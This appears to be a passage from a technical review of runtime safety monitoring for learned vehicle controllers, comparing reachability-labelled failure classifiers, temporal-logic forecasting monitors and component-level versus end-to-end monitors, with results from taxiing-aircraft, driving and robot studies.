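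The outcome y is known only when it is too late to act, so it has to be predicted. Engineers can train a classifier to recognise dangerous situations from many examples with known outcomes. They can also forecast the vehicle's motion and check whether the forecast violates the requirement.

### Computing which states lead to failure

The detector that Gupta and colleagues built for a taxiing aircraft is a classifier trained on simulated failures. To label its training images, they first computed the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft, steered by its own network, will leave the runway within a given time.

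Let p be the aircraft's offset from the centreline in metres, and let l(x) = 10 − |p| be its distance from the failure limit. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the aircraft will reach between time t and the end of the period. A state is in the tube if V is zero or less. The aircraft in the earlier example, 9.5 metres from the centreline and pointing outward, has l = 0.5 but a negative V because it is about to cross the limit.

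The computation works backwards. At the end of the period, V equals l. One short step Δ earlier,

V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x′, t + Δ) )

where x′ is the state that the aircraft reaches from x in one step. Gupta and colleagues solve the continuous-time version of this rule, a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, over a period of eight seconds.

Finding x′ requires the steering command at x, which depends on the camera image there. No formula gives this image, so the researchers rendered it in a flight simulator, X-Plane. They did this for every combination of 101 offsets, 101 distances along the runway and 101 headings, or about one million states. For each image, the network estimated the state, and the steering rule computed the command from that estimate.

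Working backwards saves time because one image is reused for every path that passes near its grid point. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, an extended version of the work, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) estimate that simulating a million separate paths would take about 70 days. The grid method takes about 19 hours for one runway under several lighting and cloud conditions.

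Each condition needs its own tube, because the same state can be safe in one light and unsafe in another. From one starting state, the network misidentified a marking beside the runway as the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error. From another state, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night, when the network failed to detect the centreline.

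### Training and testing the taxiing detector

Gupta and colleagues computed twelve tubes, for three runways at 9 am and 9 pm under clear and overcast skies. For each tube, they picked 20,000 random states, rendered the images, and labelled an image unsafe if its state was in the tube. This gave 240,000 labelled images without manual work. They then trained EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, to predict the label from a single image. Training took about an hour on one graphics card.

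The test used the same three runways at 5 pm, a time missing from the training data, and two new runways, at Newark and San Francisco. Recall was between 90% and 97%. Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classified correctly, was between 90% and 98%. Both were lowest at San Francisco.

These figures also give a rough false-alarm rate. In one test condition at Grant County International Airport, about a quarter of the states were unsafe. With a recall of 91.5% and an accuracy of 95.9%, the detector would flag about 2.6% of the safe images there.

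Many of the images the classifier flagged showed the aircraft close to the edge of the runway, where most states in the training data were unsafe. It also flagged images with markings that the steering network confuses with the centreline, a weakness researchers had previously found by examining failures by hand. It flagged one position by day but correctly accepted it at night, when the runway lights help the steering network locate the aircraft.

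Most of the detector's own errors occurred near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels because one aircraft just stays on the runway and the other just leaves it. A classifier that receives one image at a time has little information to distinguish them. The detector also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines. The lines caused the steering network to make errors, but no training runway had any, so the classifier had no examples of this failure.

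#### Slowing down after an alarm

As a fallback, the aircraft reduces its speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image and returns to normal control at the first unflagged one. In one test condition at Grant County, this reduced the share of states that lead off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. Running the detector reduced the number of images the system could process per second from 33 to 25.

At 25 images a second, the fallback slows the aircraft by only 0.25 m/s every second. Stopping from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 metres, so stronger braking would probably prevent failure from more of the states.

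The motion equations may also overstate how much the fallback helps. They make turning rate depend only on the steering command, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly. With real steering geometry, turning rate is also proportional to speed. An aircraft that steered the same way at each position would then follow the same path more slowly, so slowing down would help only if the aircraft stopped in time or the network's estimates improved.

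The slowing fallback did better in the extended version, where the share of failing states fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. Chakraborty and colleagues changed both how they computed the tube and the alarm threshold, so the improvement may not come from better detection alone. They also tried a fallback that steers by satellite positioning, with simulated errors of about 1 metre and 1 degree, which also made the set of failing states much smaller.

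#### Comparison with perception error and ensembles

Gupta and colleagues compared the tube with two sets of labels that describe only the perception network. In the first set, an image is anomalous if the network's estimation error exceeds a threshold. The aircraft returned safely towards the centreline in one region of the state space where the error was above the threshold, but left the runway in another where the error was below it.

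The harmless error is larger than the fatal one, so any threshold low enough to catch the fatal error also flags the harmless one. This problem remains even though the labels use the true error, which a real perception monitor could only estimate.

The second set marks an image as anomalous if five versions of the network, trained from different initial weights, give conflicting estimates for it. The five networks gave similar but wrong estimates in one corner of the state space, where the aircraft was going to fail, and conflicting estimates near the centre, where it was safe.

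Chakraborty and colleagues added a third alternative, SCOD, which measures how much an input's effect on the network differs from the effects of the training images. SCOD matched the tube better than the other two but still missed many failing states on one side of the runway.

The evidence for all three comparisons consists of maps of the flagged states. Neither paper gives recall or false-alarm rates for the alternatives, so the maps show that perception error and system failure do not always coincide, but not how often they differ.

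#### Choosing a threshold for recall

The extended version also sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using only unsafe images for calibration. If 99.5% of these images score above the threshold, about 99.5% of new unsafe images should as well, provided they come from the same conditions. With 40,000 calibration images, this target set the threshold at a 1.9% probability of failure, as estimated by the classifier.

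| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% | 82–85% |
| Calibrated on the training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 70–72% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 65–67% |

The calibrated threshold slightly missed its recall target because the test conditions were new. Recalibration met the target, but it needs labelled images from the runway where the aircraft will operate. At San Francisco, about a third of all classifications were wrong after recalibration, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms. The recall target applies to single images, so the detector could miss every image in a few runs and still meet it.

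### Estimating collision risk from a driving plan

In road traffic, the outcome also depends on other people, so engineers cannot compute a tube from the car's motion alone. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from recorded traffic instead. It monitored planners that turn camera images into a path for the next three seconds. About 8% of plans counted as collisions, meaning that they came within 1 metre of the position that another road user actually reached.

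RiskMonitor is a small network attached to a trained planner without changing it. One version uses only the planner's internal features for the planned path and for each nearby road user. A second version also uses the distances between the planned path and the paths the planner predicts for other road users. It adds the highest risk score of any single road user to its overall score, because a collision with just one road user is a failure.

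RiskMonitor was trained on 700 scenes from nuScenes and tested on 150 others with four planners. The second version had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91. A simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted paths reached 0.72 to 0.79. The rule's alarms were usually right, but it scored about half of the collisions zero because the predicted paths did not overlap the plan.

It is hard to tell from single-frame scores how often a driver would hear an alarm, so Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive frames into events. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. The test data contain only 50 minutes of driving, far too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

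No car carried out these plans, so later plans might have corrected a bad one. Another test ran one planner, UniAD, in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Every scenario puts another road user on a collision course with the car. When the risk reached a threshold, the car braked to a standstill. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a collision, and its last row averages the three kinds of scenario.

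| Scenario | No monitor | Overlap rule | RiskMonitor, features only | RiskMonitor, features and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Braking on RiskMonitor's alarms cut collisions by almost two thirds. The overlap rule did nearly as well with stationary obstacles and vehicles approaching from the side, so the learned monitor's advantage came mostly from oncoming vehicles, where an early alarm matters most. Every scenario was dangerous, so the test didn't penalize unnecessary braking, and a monitor that braked too readily would also have scored well. Judging by its false-alarm rates on ordinary driving, RiskMonitor would probably brake far too often.

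RiskMonitor also depends on the planner's perception. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the recorded data involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a false-alarm rate of 10% of frames, for all four planners, the version that uses only features caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. Both versions caught few of them with UniAD, which passes only tracked objects to its later stages.

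### Writing a requirement as a formula

A trained failure classifier works for only one requirement. If the taxiing aircraft had to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline instead of 10, engineers would need new tubes, new labels and a new classifier. A monitor that forecasts the vehicle's motion can check its forecasts against a different requirement without changing the forecaster.

The requirement has to be exact enough for a program to check. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such requirements about quantities that change over time. It combines conditions such as "distance > 0.3" using "and", "or" and "not", along with "always", "eventually" and "until", which each take a time interval. For example, a requirement could be "always, during the next five steps, the distance to the wall is more than 0.3 metres".

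Every such formula has a robustness value ρ, of which the safety margin in the cart-pole example was one case. It is positive if a sequence of states meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For the distance requirement,

ρ = the smallest value of (distance − 0.3) over the five steps

If the forecast distances are 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50 metres, then ρ = 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15. The car would meet the requirement with 15 centimetres to spare.

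Larger formulas follow the same pattern. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose the car must also slow to below 1 m/s at some point in the five steps, and its lowest forecast speed is 0.8 m/s. That part has a value of 0.2, so the whole requirement has a value of min(0.15, 0.2) = 0.15. The sign of ρ is correct in any units, but its size is meaningful only if engineers scale the parts sensibly, because the calculation compares metres with metres per second.

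### Forecasting the robustness value

Lin and colleagues built a monitor that forecasts robustness values:

1. A neural network predicts the next five states from the last five.
2. The program calculates the robustness value ρ̂ of the predicted states.
3. It compares earlier forecasts with what then happened, and uses adaptive conformal prediction to set a margin C for overoptimistic forecasts.
4. It raises the alarm if ρ̂ < C.

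With ρ̂ = 0.15 and C = 0.20, the monitor raises an alarm even though the forecast itself meets the requirement.

Large forecasting errors widen the margin and cause false alarms. The monitor therefore saves the sequences it forecast badly, sorts them into groups, and trains an additional forecaster for each group. While the car drives, the monitor uses the forecaster whose group best matches the recent motion. It keeps the original forecaster because a retrained one predicted corners better but straight sections worse.

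Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars with neural-network controllers. In the first study, a one-tenth-scale racing car used 21 laser distance readings to drive around a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide, and had to stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls. The researchers then removed up to five of these readings or added noise to them. In the second study, a race car on a two-lane track had to stay more than 5.4 metres from other vehicles. Ordinary runs included one other vehicle, and the hardest test included up to five.

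Each group of three numbers below gives recall, precision (the share of alarms followed by a violation) and warning time in steps. The longest possible warning is five steps.

| Test | Forecast alone | With margin | With margin and extra forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, ordinary runs | 0.40 / 0.93 / 2.8 | 0.90 / 0.56 / 4.5 | – |
| Small car, five readings missing | 0.48 / 1.00 / 2.9 | 0.56 / 0.92 / 3.1 | 0.94 / 0.76 / 4.8 |
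| Small car, strongest noise | 0.79 / 0.97 / 4.0 | 0.96 / 0.61 / 4.8 | 0.98 / 0.79 / 4.9 |
| Race car, up to five others | 0.82 / 0.71 / 4.2 | 0.97 / 0.54 / 4.9 | 0.98 / 0.59 / 4.9 |

The forecast alone missed more than half of the violations in the small car's ordinary runs. Adding the margin caught 90% of them, but almost half of the alarms were then false. The margin also had to adapt when conditions changed. A fixed margin calibrated to cover 90% of forecasting errors on ordinary runs covered only 64% of errors when the race car had up to five other cars around it.

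With five readings missing, the margin barely helped, and almost all of the improvement came from the extra forecasters, which Lin and colleagues had trained on sequences from the same kind of disturbance. The last column therefore shows how the monitor performs on a kind of disturbance included in its training data. The middle column, where the monitor missed 44% of violations, better indicates how it would perform on a new kind.

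The monitor also receives error-free data on the car's state, the map and the obstacles. When the researchers removed laser readings, only the controller lost information. They made this assumption to separate monitoring from state estimation and object detection, but the problems are hard to separate in a real vehicle. For example, a monitor that relied on the taxiing aircraft's own estimates would not detect a constant 2-metre error in them.

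### Forecasting safety for a bought-in component

A company that builds a vehicle often buys its trained components from suppliers and cannot inspect their training data or internal values. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, designed a monitor for this situation. It reads three things:

- the component's recent outputs, such as its estimates of offset and heading
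- a description of the conditions, such as the time of day and cloud cover
- the recent values of a safety metric

For an aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, the metric is |offset| − 5. It has the opposite sign to a robustness value, so zero or more means a violation. The monitor forecasts a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, about the minimum time a person needs to take over. It raises the alarm if a chosen upper quantile of the forecast reaches zero. With the 95% quantile, for example, the true value is forecast to be higher only 5% of the time.

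Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated taxi runs of about 200 seconds each, using an open-source version of the taxiing network. One of the requirements limited the heading error to 5 degrees. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which can combine fixed conditions with changing measurements, forecast best.

| Forecast level | Offset: precision | Offset: recall | Heading: precision | Heading: recall |
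|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.804 | 0.618 |
| 95% | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.515 | 0.815 |
| 99.5% | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.308 | 0.932 |

The near-perfect offset results include many violations that were easy to forecast. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline and stayed there, so the monitor could predict a violation in the next three seconds by assuming that nothing would change. The heading results are probably a better guide to how well the monitor predicts new violations. Catching 93% of the heading violations meant that more than two thirds of the monitor's alarms were false.

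The training data also came from earlier parts of the same runs as the test data, so the test does not show how well the monitor would work on a new run. In a smaller study of 175 episodes from a simulated lane-keeping car, each about 17 seconds long, the same forecaster had a recall of 0.985 at the 99.5% level.

The monitor needs no access to the component's internals, but it needs the true offset at every step. The simulator supplied this offset, and Sharifi and colleagues suggest that a real aircraft could get it from satellite positioning. An aircraft with positioning that accurate could also check the camera's estimate directly, so the forecast is most useful for judging whether a disagreement between the two will become dangerous.

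### Checking changing requirements from images

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the robustness value from images instead of assuming access to the true state. Operators can change the requirement between missions without retraining the monitor.

The method starts from a fixed list of building blocks. Each block is a statement that some quantity was acceptable either throughout a time interval or at least once during it. The experiments used seven basic quantities, such as the clearance ahead, and five intervals of up to 16 steps, which gives 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 blocks. A neural network estimates the robustness value of every block from recent images. An operator can then join blocks with "and" and "or", and the program takes the smallest of their values for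 "and" and the largest for "or".

Taking a minimum or maximum never makes an error larger, so if each block's estimate is at most 0.5 too high, the value of any combination is also at most 0.5 too high. A single error margin q, calibrated for all blocks with conformal prediction, therefore works for every possible combination. The monitor certifies a requirement as met only if its estimated value minus q is positive. Recalculating q from stored errors for only the blocks in a particular requirement can give a narrower margin, and the results below use this version.

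Hoxha and colleagues compared this design with a simpler one that estimates only the seven current quantities and stores its earlier estimates. The simpler network has an easier task, but its margin must cover the worst error over all the steps in the interval. The requirement in the table is that the clearance ahead has been acceptable throughout the interval. This requirement was met at essentially every step, so an ideal monitor would certify 100% of them. The target confidence was 90%.

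| Test | Interval | Blocks: margin | Blocks: steps certified | Current values: margin | Current values: steps certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot among pedestrians | 1 step | 0.33 | 98.9% | 0.21 | 98.6% |
| Simulated robot among pedestrians | 16 steps | 0.56 | 87.4% | 2.25 | 60.0% |
| Recorded Waymo driving | 1 step | 0.81 | 98.1% | 0.91 | 98.1% |
| Recorded Waymo driving | 16 steps | 1.91 | 85.5% | 2.94 | 74.4% |

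Requirements that the vehicle sometimes broke were much harder to certify. One such requirement held at 62% of the steps in the Waymo data. The block design certified it at 33% of steps and was right at 91% of those, while the simpler design certified it at 16% of steps and was right at 97% of those.

Both tests used small overhead images, and for the Waymo data the researchers drew them from recorded positions. Estimating distances from a car's own cameras would be harder, and the margins would probably be wider.

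The 90% confidence in these results applies to one randomly chosen moment in each drive. A guarantee that covers every moment of a drive at once needs a much larger margin. For clearance ahead over four steps of Waymo driving, the larger margin reduced the share of certified steps from 97% to 64% with the block design and from 91% to 75% with the simpler design.

Unlike the forecasting monitors, this one checks only the recent past. Its formulas use past-time temporal logic, so it doesn't have to predict what other road users will do, but it also cannot by itself warn of a coming collision. Engineers could get a warning by requiring more clearance than the vehicle strictly needs, such as enough room to brake from its current speed, so that the monitor stops certifying the requirement while the vehicle can still stop.

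## Component monitoring and end-to-end monitoring compared

Component-level and end-to-end monitors can give different results at the same moment. If the taxiing aircraft's camera network always reads 2 metres too high, a perception monitor should raise an alarm, but a monitor that predicts whether the aircraft will leave the runway should not, because the aircraft stays well inside the 10-metre limit. Computing power and test data are limited, so engineers have to decide how far to rely on each monitor.

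### The case for end-to-end monitoring

A safety monitor is meant to prevent system-level failures, and a software error causes harm only if it changes what the vehicle does. Developers also want to know about harmless errors, which may become harmful later, but the software can log those without stopping the vehicle.

**2. A component can make an error without causing the system to fail.** Sharifi and colleagues describe a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and still keeps a safe distance. In the taxiing tests by Gupta and colleagues, some harmless estimation errors were larger than errors that caused the aircraft to leave the runway. Sinha and colleagues note that a finished system must fail extremely rarely, even if its learned components often make errors. If a component makes one error a minute and the vehicle fails once in 1,000 hours, there are 60,000 component errors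 for every vehicle failure.

However, *EMPERROR* (2024) fed realistic detection errors to a learned driving planner and found that even minor errors can cause unsafe behaviour, so a monitor can't ignore small errors. But this result also supports the premise, because it means that an error's size is a poor guide to its danger.

A system can fail without any component making an error. Sharifi and colleagues note that some accidents come from unsafe interactions between components that are each reliable. Engineers can treat these interactions as design faults and remove them before deployment, but only if testing has revealed them.

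**4. A monitor can predict system-level failure in time from the data available at runtime.** This is the weakest premise. The forecasting monitor of Lin and colleagues received error-free data on the car's state but still missed 44% of violations under a disturbance for which it had no extra forecasters. Defenders can reply that component monitors also fail in new conditions. For example, frosted blur nearly doubled a runway detector's errors, but an out-of-distribution monitor hardly reacted. Neither result settles whether the premise holds, which depends on the system and has to be tested.

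If all four premises hold, an alarm should mean that the whole system is about to fail.

### The case for component monitoring

**1. Locating a fault helps people and software respond to it.** *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of driving software, lists the ability to trace an error to one module as one of the main advantages of modular design. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) shows how two monitors can distinguish two problems for an aircraft that follows a centreline. One monitor tracks the input images, and the other tracks the aircraft's offset and heading errors. If the camera degrades slightly, the images become grainier but the distribution of the errors stays the same, so only the image monitor raises an alarm. If the surroundings differ from the training data, both monitors raise an alarm.

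Different faults can produce the same pattern of scores, but that matters only when they call for different responses.

**2. Engineers can test and replace components separately.** They can check a new camera network on labelled images before anyone drives the car. These tests help find bad components, but a component can pass its own test and still make the system worse, so engineers also need to test the whole system. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran object detectors at low and high resolution. When the higher resolution changed the quality of the driving decision, it made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of cases.

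**3. Component monitors can be built without examples of system-level failure.** An autoencoder, a feature distance or a dynamics residual needs only normal data. A simulator can supply many failures, as it did for the taxiing detector, but only for the conditions that engineers think to simulate. Measuring how many failures a component monitor misses still requires examples of failure.

**4. A component monitor can detect a fault before it becomes dangerous.** It can recognise a frozen camera image at once, even if the car would not hit anything for another ten seconds. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, uncertainty scores gave several seconds' warning of most simulated failures. The drawback of early alarms is that many of the faults would have remained harmless.

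These premises support the claim that engineers can build and maintain component monitors. They are compatible with the claim that an alarm should concern the whole system, so a vehicle may need both component and end-to-end monitors.

### Five hard cases

#### Errors that cancel

The taxiing aircraft's steering rule subtracts 0.74 degrees for each metre of estimated offset and 0.44 degrees for each degree of estimated heading. If the network overestimates the offset by 1 metre and underestimates the heading by 1.68 degrees, the two errors cancel and the steering command is correct. A perception monitor might still stop the aircraft, while a good end-to-end monitor would let it continue.

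However, the two errors would no longer cancel if engineers retrained the network and removed only the heading error. The aircraft would then settle 1 metre from the centreline. A record of both component errors would have let them foresee this.

#### A small bias that accumulates

If the camera fails and the aircraft steers by odometry with a half-degree heading error, then at 5 metres per second it drifts sideways at 5 × sin 0.5° = 0.044 metres per second. A monitor that compares positions a tenth of a second apart would have to detect a gap of 4 millimetres. The aircraft breaks Boeing's 1.5-metre rule after 34 seconds.

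A three-second forecast does little better, because the aircraft drifts only 13 centimetres in that time. The forecast would trigger an alarm just before the violation, and only if the monitor had an accurate position from another source. With that source, a component monitor that adds up evidence could detect the drift much earlier.

Most errors fade over time instead of accumulating like this. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models the effect of one module's error on the next as α exp(−βt), where α is the immediate effect and β is the rate at which newer sensor data override it. A constant bias, however, adds new error at every step, and odometry alone provides no data to correct it.

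#### Normal scores with an unsafe combination

A car travels at 20 m/s, and its component monitors allow images up to 0.2 seconds old, planning times up to 0.3 seconds, and distance estimates up to 3 metres too long. With all three at their limits, the car brakes 20 × (0.2 + 0.3) + 3 = 13 metres too late. If it has 10 metres to spare, it crashes even though every component score is normal.

An end-to-end monitor can learn that a combination of component behaviors is dangerous even when each component is within its own limits. Engineers can also set the component limits so that every permitted combination is safe, but tighter limits cause more alarms. Confidence composition is based on this principle of setting limits for safe combinations.

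Some failures don't violate any component's limits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can grasp the wrong cup without triggering any system-health alarm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested faulty high-level commands in simulated highway traffic. The usual safety checks did not detect commands that were physically safe but made the mission impossible, as when a car stays in its lane until it has missed its exit. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command improved mission success.

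#### One cause that upsets every score

*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a test in which a sensor failure injected into the software of automated shuttles set off several diagnosis modules. An end-to-end monitor would at best have raised one alarm, which would have been enough to stop the shuttle but would not have helped with the repair. If the monitor used the failed sensor, it could have failed too.

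The many component alarms are confusing by themselves, but the framework also has a graph of the dependencies between modules. When a sensor and all the modules that depend on it show errors, the sensor is the natural place to look first.

#### A controller update

Suppose a controller turns the aircraft back towards the centre at 8 degrees per second, and a gentler replacement turns it at 4. An aircraft 9.2 metres from the centreline with its nose 10 degrees outward drifts another 0.54 metres under the old controller and stays on the runway, but drifts 1.09 metres under the new one and leaves it. In the end-to-end monitor's training data, an image from this position is labelled "safe", which is wrong under the new controller.

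If only the steering rule changes, engineers can keep the simulated images and the network's estimates, but they must recompute the labels and retrain the end-to-end monitor. For a real robot, they may need to collect new examples of failures. A perception monitor can keep its reference because the camera network is the same, but engineers still need to check its threshold because the new controller may take the aircraft to positions that were rare before.

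### Comparisons on the same closed-loop system

Few studies test component and end-to-end monitoring on the same system. The taxiing comparison mapped the flagged states but gave no false-alarm rates for the component scores. Liu and colleagues used real robots to compare scores that measure departure from normal behaviour with monitors trained to recognise failure. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

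| Monitor | Reference | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Consistency of plans | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 |
| Random network distillation | Normal features | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| logpZO | Normal observations | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| FIPER | Normal features and plans | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| SAFE | Failures | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| ReAP, either alarm | Failures | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

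Monitors trained on failures did best or tied for best on every task, but the best score without failure training came close on two of the three. That score differed from task to task, so an engineer would not know in advance which to choose. STAC and FIPER took about 224 milliseconds per check, compared with 67 for the robot's policy alone, while the small SAFE network added no measurable time.

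This is only a partial test of the main question because all the monitored policies turn images into commands, with no separate perception output or dynamics model to check.

Two versions of another study compared ways to build an end-to-end monitor for simulated vehicles that steer by camera. A monolithic predictor estimates future safety directly from images, while a composite one compresses the images, forecasts the future and judges whether the forecast is safe. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) found that the monolithic predictors did better and that the composite ones deteriorated faster as the forecast got longer. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found the reverse.

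Both versions hypothesized that composite predictors would perform best over long periods. The later one attributes their success to dividing a hard problem into easier steps. The ranking changed between versions, so it probably depends on how well the forecaster works, and neither version settles which architecture is better. The 2023 version also compared predictors for one controller with predictors meant to work for any controller. Monolithic predictors could be made to work across controllers with almost no loss of performance, which would reduce retraining after a controller update.

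### An audit of internal-feature monitors

Many component monitors read a network's internal features, which requires access that a supplier may not grant. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether this access improves failure prediction. They trained small classifiers to predict the failures of two driving networks, using internal features for some classifiers and signals that anyone can observe for others.

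#### Map generation

LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes using seven cameras. The researchers matched predicted lanes to true ones and counted a frame as a failure if the average gap between their lines exceeded 0.5 metres. They tested the monitors on 4,439 frames.

| Information | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | Novelty | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty | 0.729 |
| Both kinds of feature | Trained on failures | 0.780 |
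| Predicted lanes | Trained on failures | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both kinds of feature | Trained on failures | 0.811 |

The monitor that used only the predicted lanes took 167 numbers as input, including the lanes' confidence, length, curvature and overlap. Adding the internal features changed its AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. The change averaged +0.0061 over five training runs, with an interval from −0.0158 to 0.0273.

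Advani and colleagues also combined the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs. When this combination rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.78%, compared with 32.86% without the internal features. Any benefit the test did not detect is therefore likely to be small.

#### Planning

VAD is an end-to-end driving network that plans a path for the next three seconds. Under the main definition of failure, a plan failed if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path. One monitor took 512 internal planning features as input. The other took 24 numbers: nine for the car's state, three for the driving command (such as turn left) and twelve for the planned path.

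| Definition of failure | Internal features | State, command and path | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Average distance over 2 m, or a collision the driver avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Sideways error over 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading error over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
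| Path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The researchers found no statistically resolved gain from adding internal features under any definition for which they tested this. For the second definition, the state and command alone reached 0.753 and the path and command reached 0.815, both below the internal features. An audit that used either of these as its baseline would have concluded that internal features brought a gain.

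The first four definitions compare the planned path with the driver's. This could unfairly favor the monitor that uses observable signals, because those signals include the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two definitions, whose labels depend on road users and boundaries that this monitor cannot observe. Even with these definitions, the internal features did no better than the observable signals.

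#### Turning versus driving straight

The high scores for heading errors are misleading. These errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone scored 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where most of the errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance.

In an invented set of 1,000 driving frames, 800 are on straight roads, where 2% fail, and 200 are in turns, where 40% fail. A monitor that detects only whether the car is turning has an AUROC of 0.85. But it gives all 200 frames in turns the same score, so it can't help the car decide which turns to abandon. Engineers should therefore test monitors separately for each kind of manoeuvre.

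Elapsed time can mislead in the same way in robot tests, because failed runs usually last longer. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the score in FIPER with a clock that used no sensors. On one pushing task, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, and it matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. The clock was never significantly better than FIPER when the measure also rewarded early alarms.

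A clock, which predicts failure from elapsed time alone, can reach a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + D), where D is the largest gap at any step between the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended. If the gap is largest at step 60, when 90% of successful runs and no failed runs have ended, the limit is 0.95. In 816 new runs, Li and colleagues raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965 just by changing when a run ended.

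They also found that adding camera images to a robot's own state and actions raised AUROC by 0.0035 in 1,248 runs of two tasks, well below the 0.02 they had set in advance as worthwhile. Like the driving audit, this suggests that observable signals already contain much of the information that monitors use.

#### What the audit can establish

The driving data were recordings, so the car never carried out the plans. A later plan might have corrected a bad one, and a path that differs from the human driver's may be just as safe. After three seconds, 79% of plans were more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the driver's position, but only 31.5% were more than 1 metre to the side, so much of the disagreement concerned speed. The measure for LaneSegNet did not account for missing or falsely detected lanes. The audit covered two networks and used fairly simple classifiers, and more elaborate classifiers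 might extract more information from the features.

*Progress Probes P²* reports a different ranking of monitors for robot policies. In 600 runs, monitors that used a policy's internal features performed best overall. Both results can be right, because ranking monitors separately does not test whether internal features improve a strong monitor of observable signals.

The audit is only partly relevant to the choice between component and end-to-end monitoring, because it compares sources of information and an end-to-end monitor can use either source. Most of its monitors also learned from the same failure labels. Its novelty scores are more relevant because they measure how much inputs differ from a component's training data, without using failures. For LaneSegNet, these scores predicted the network's own errors fairly well, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. For VAD, the AUROCs for predicting bad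 plans from novelty in the image and bird's-eye-view features were only 0.500 and 0.526. This fits the argument that input novelty is a poor predictor of what the system will do, but the two networks differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled test.

### Weighing a fault by its effect on the plan

Some designs start from a component fault but raise an alarm only if the fault makes the present plan dangerous. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one with three steps:

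1. A fault detector works out what perception got wrong. For example, the camera may have missed a car that the radar found.
2. A generator produces plausible scenes that correct the fault, here by adding the missing car.
3. A risk estimator forecasts the traffic in the perceived scene and in the plausible scenes, and compares how dangerous the car's plan is in each.

Every forecast gets a cost that rises with danger, for instance as the time to a collision shrinks. Let A be the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in a plausible one. The relative scenario risk is

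R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where θ is a cost level that a share p of the forecasts for the perceived scene do not exceed. R is the probability that the plan is dangerous in the corrected scene, given that it looks acceptable in the perceived one.

A and B depend on each other because most of the scene is the same, but the program can only sample them separately. It uses a lower bound that holds for any dependence. If a share v of the plausible forecasts have a cost of θ or less, then

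R ≥ 1 − min(p, v) / p

With p = 0.95 and v = 0.05, R is at least 0.947. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound, adjusted for sampling error, exceeds 0.9.

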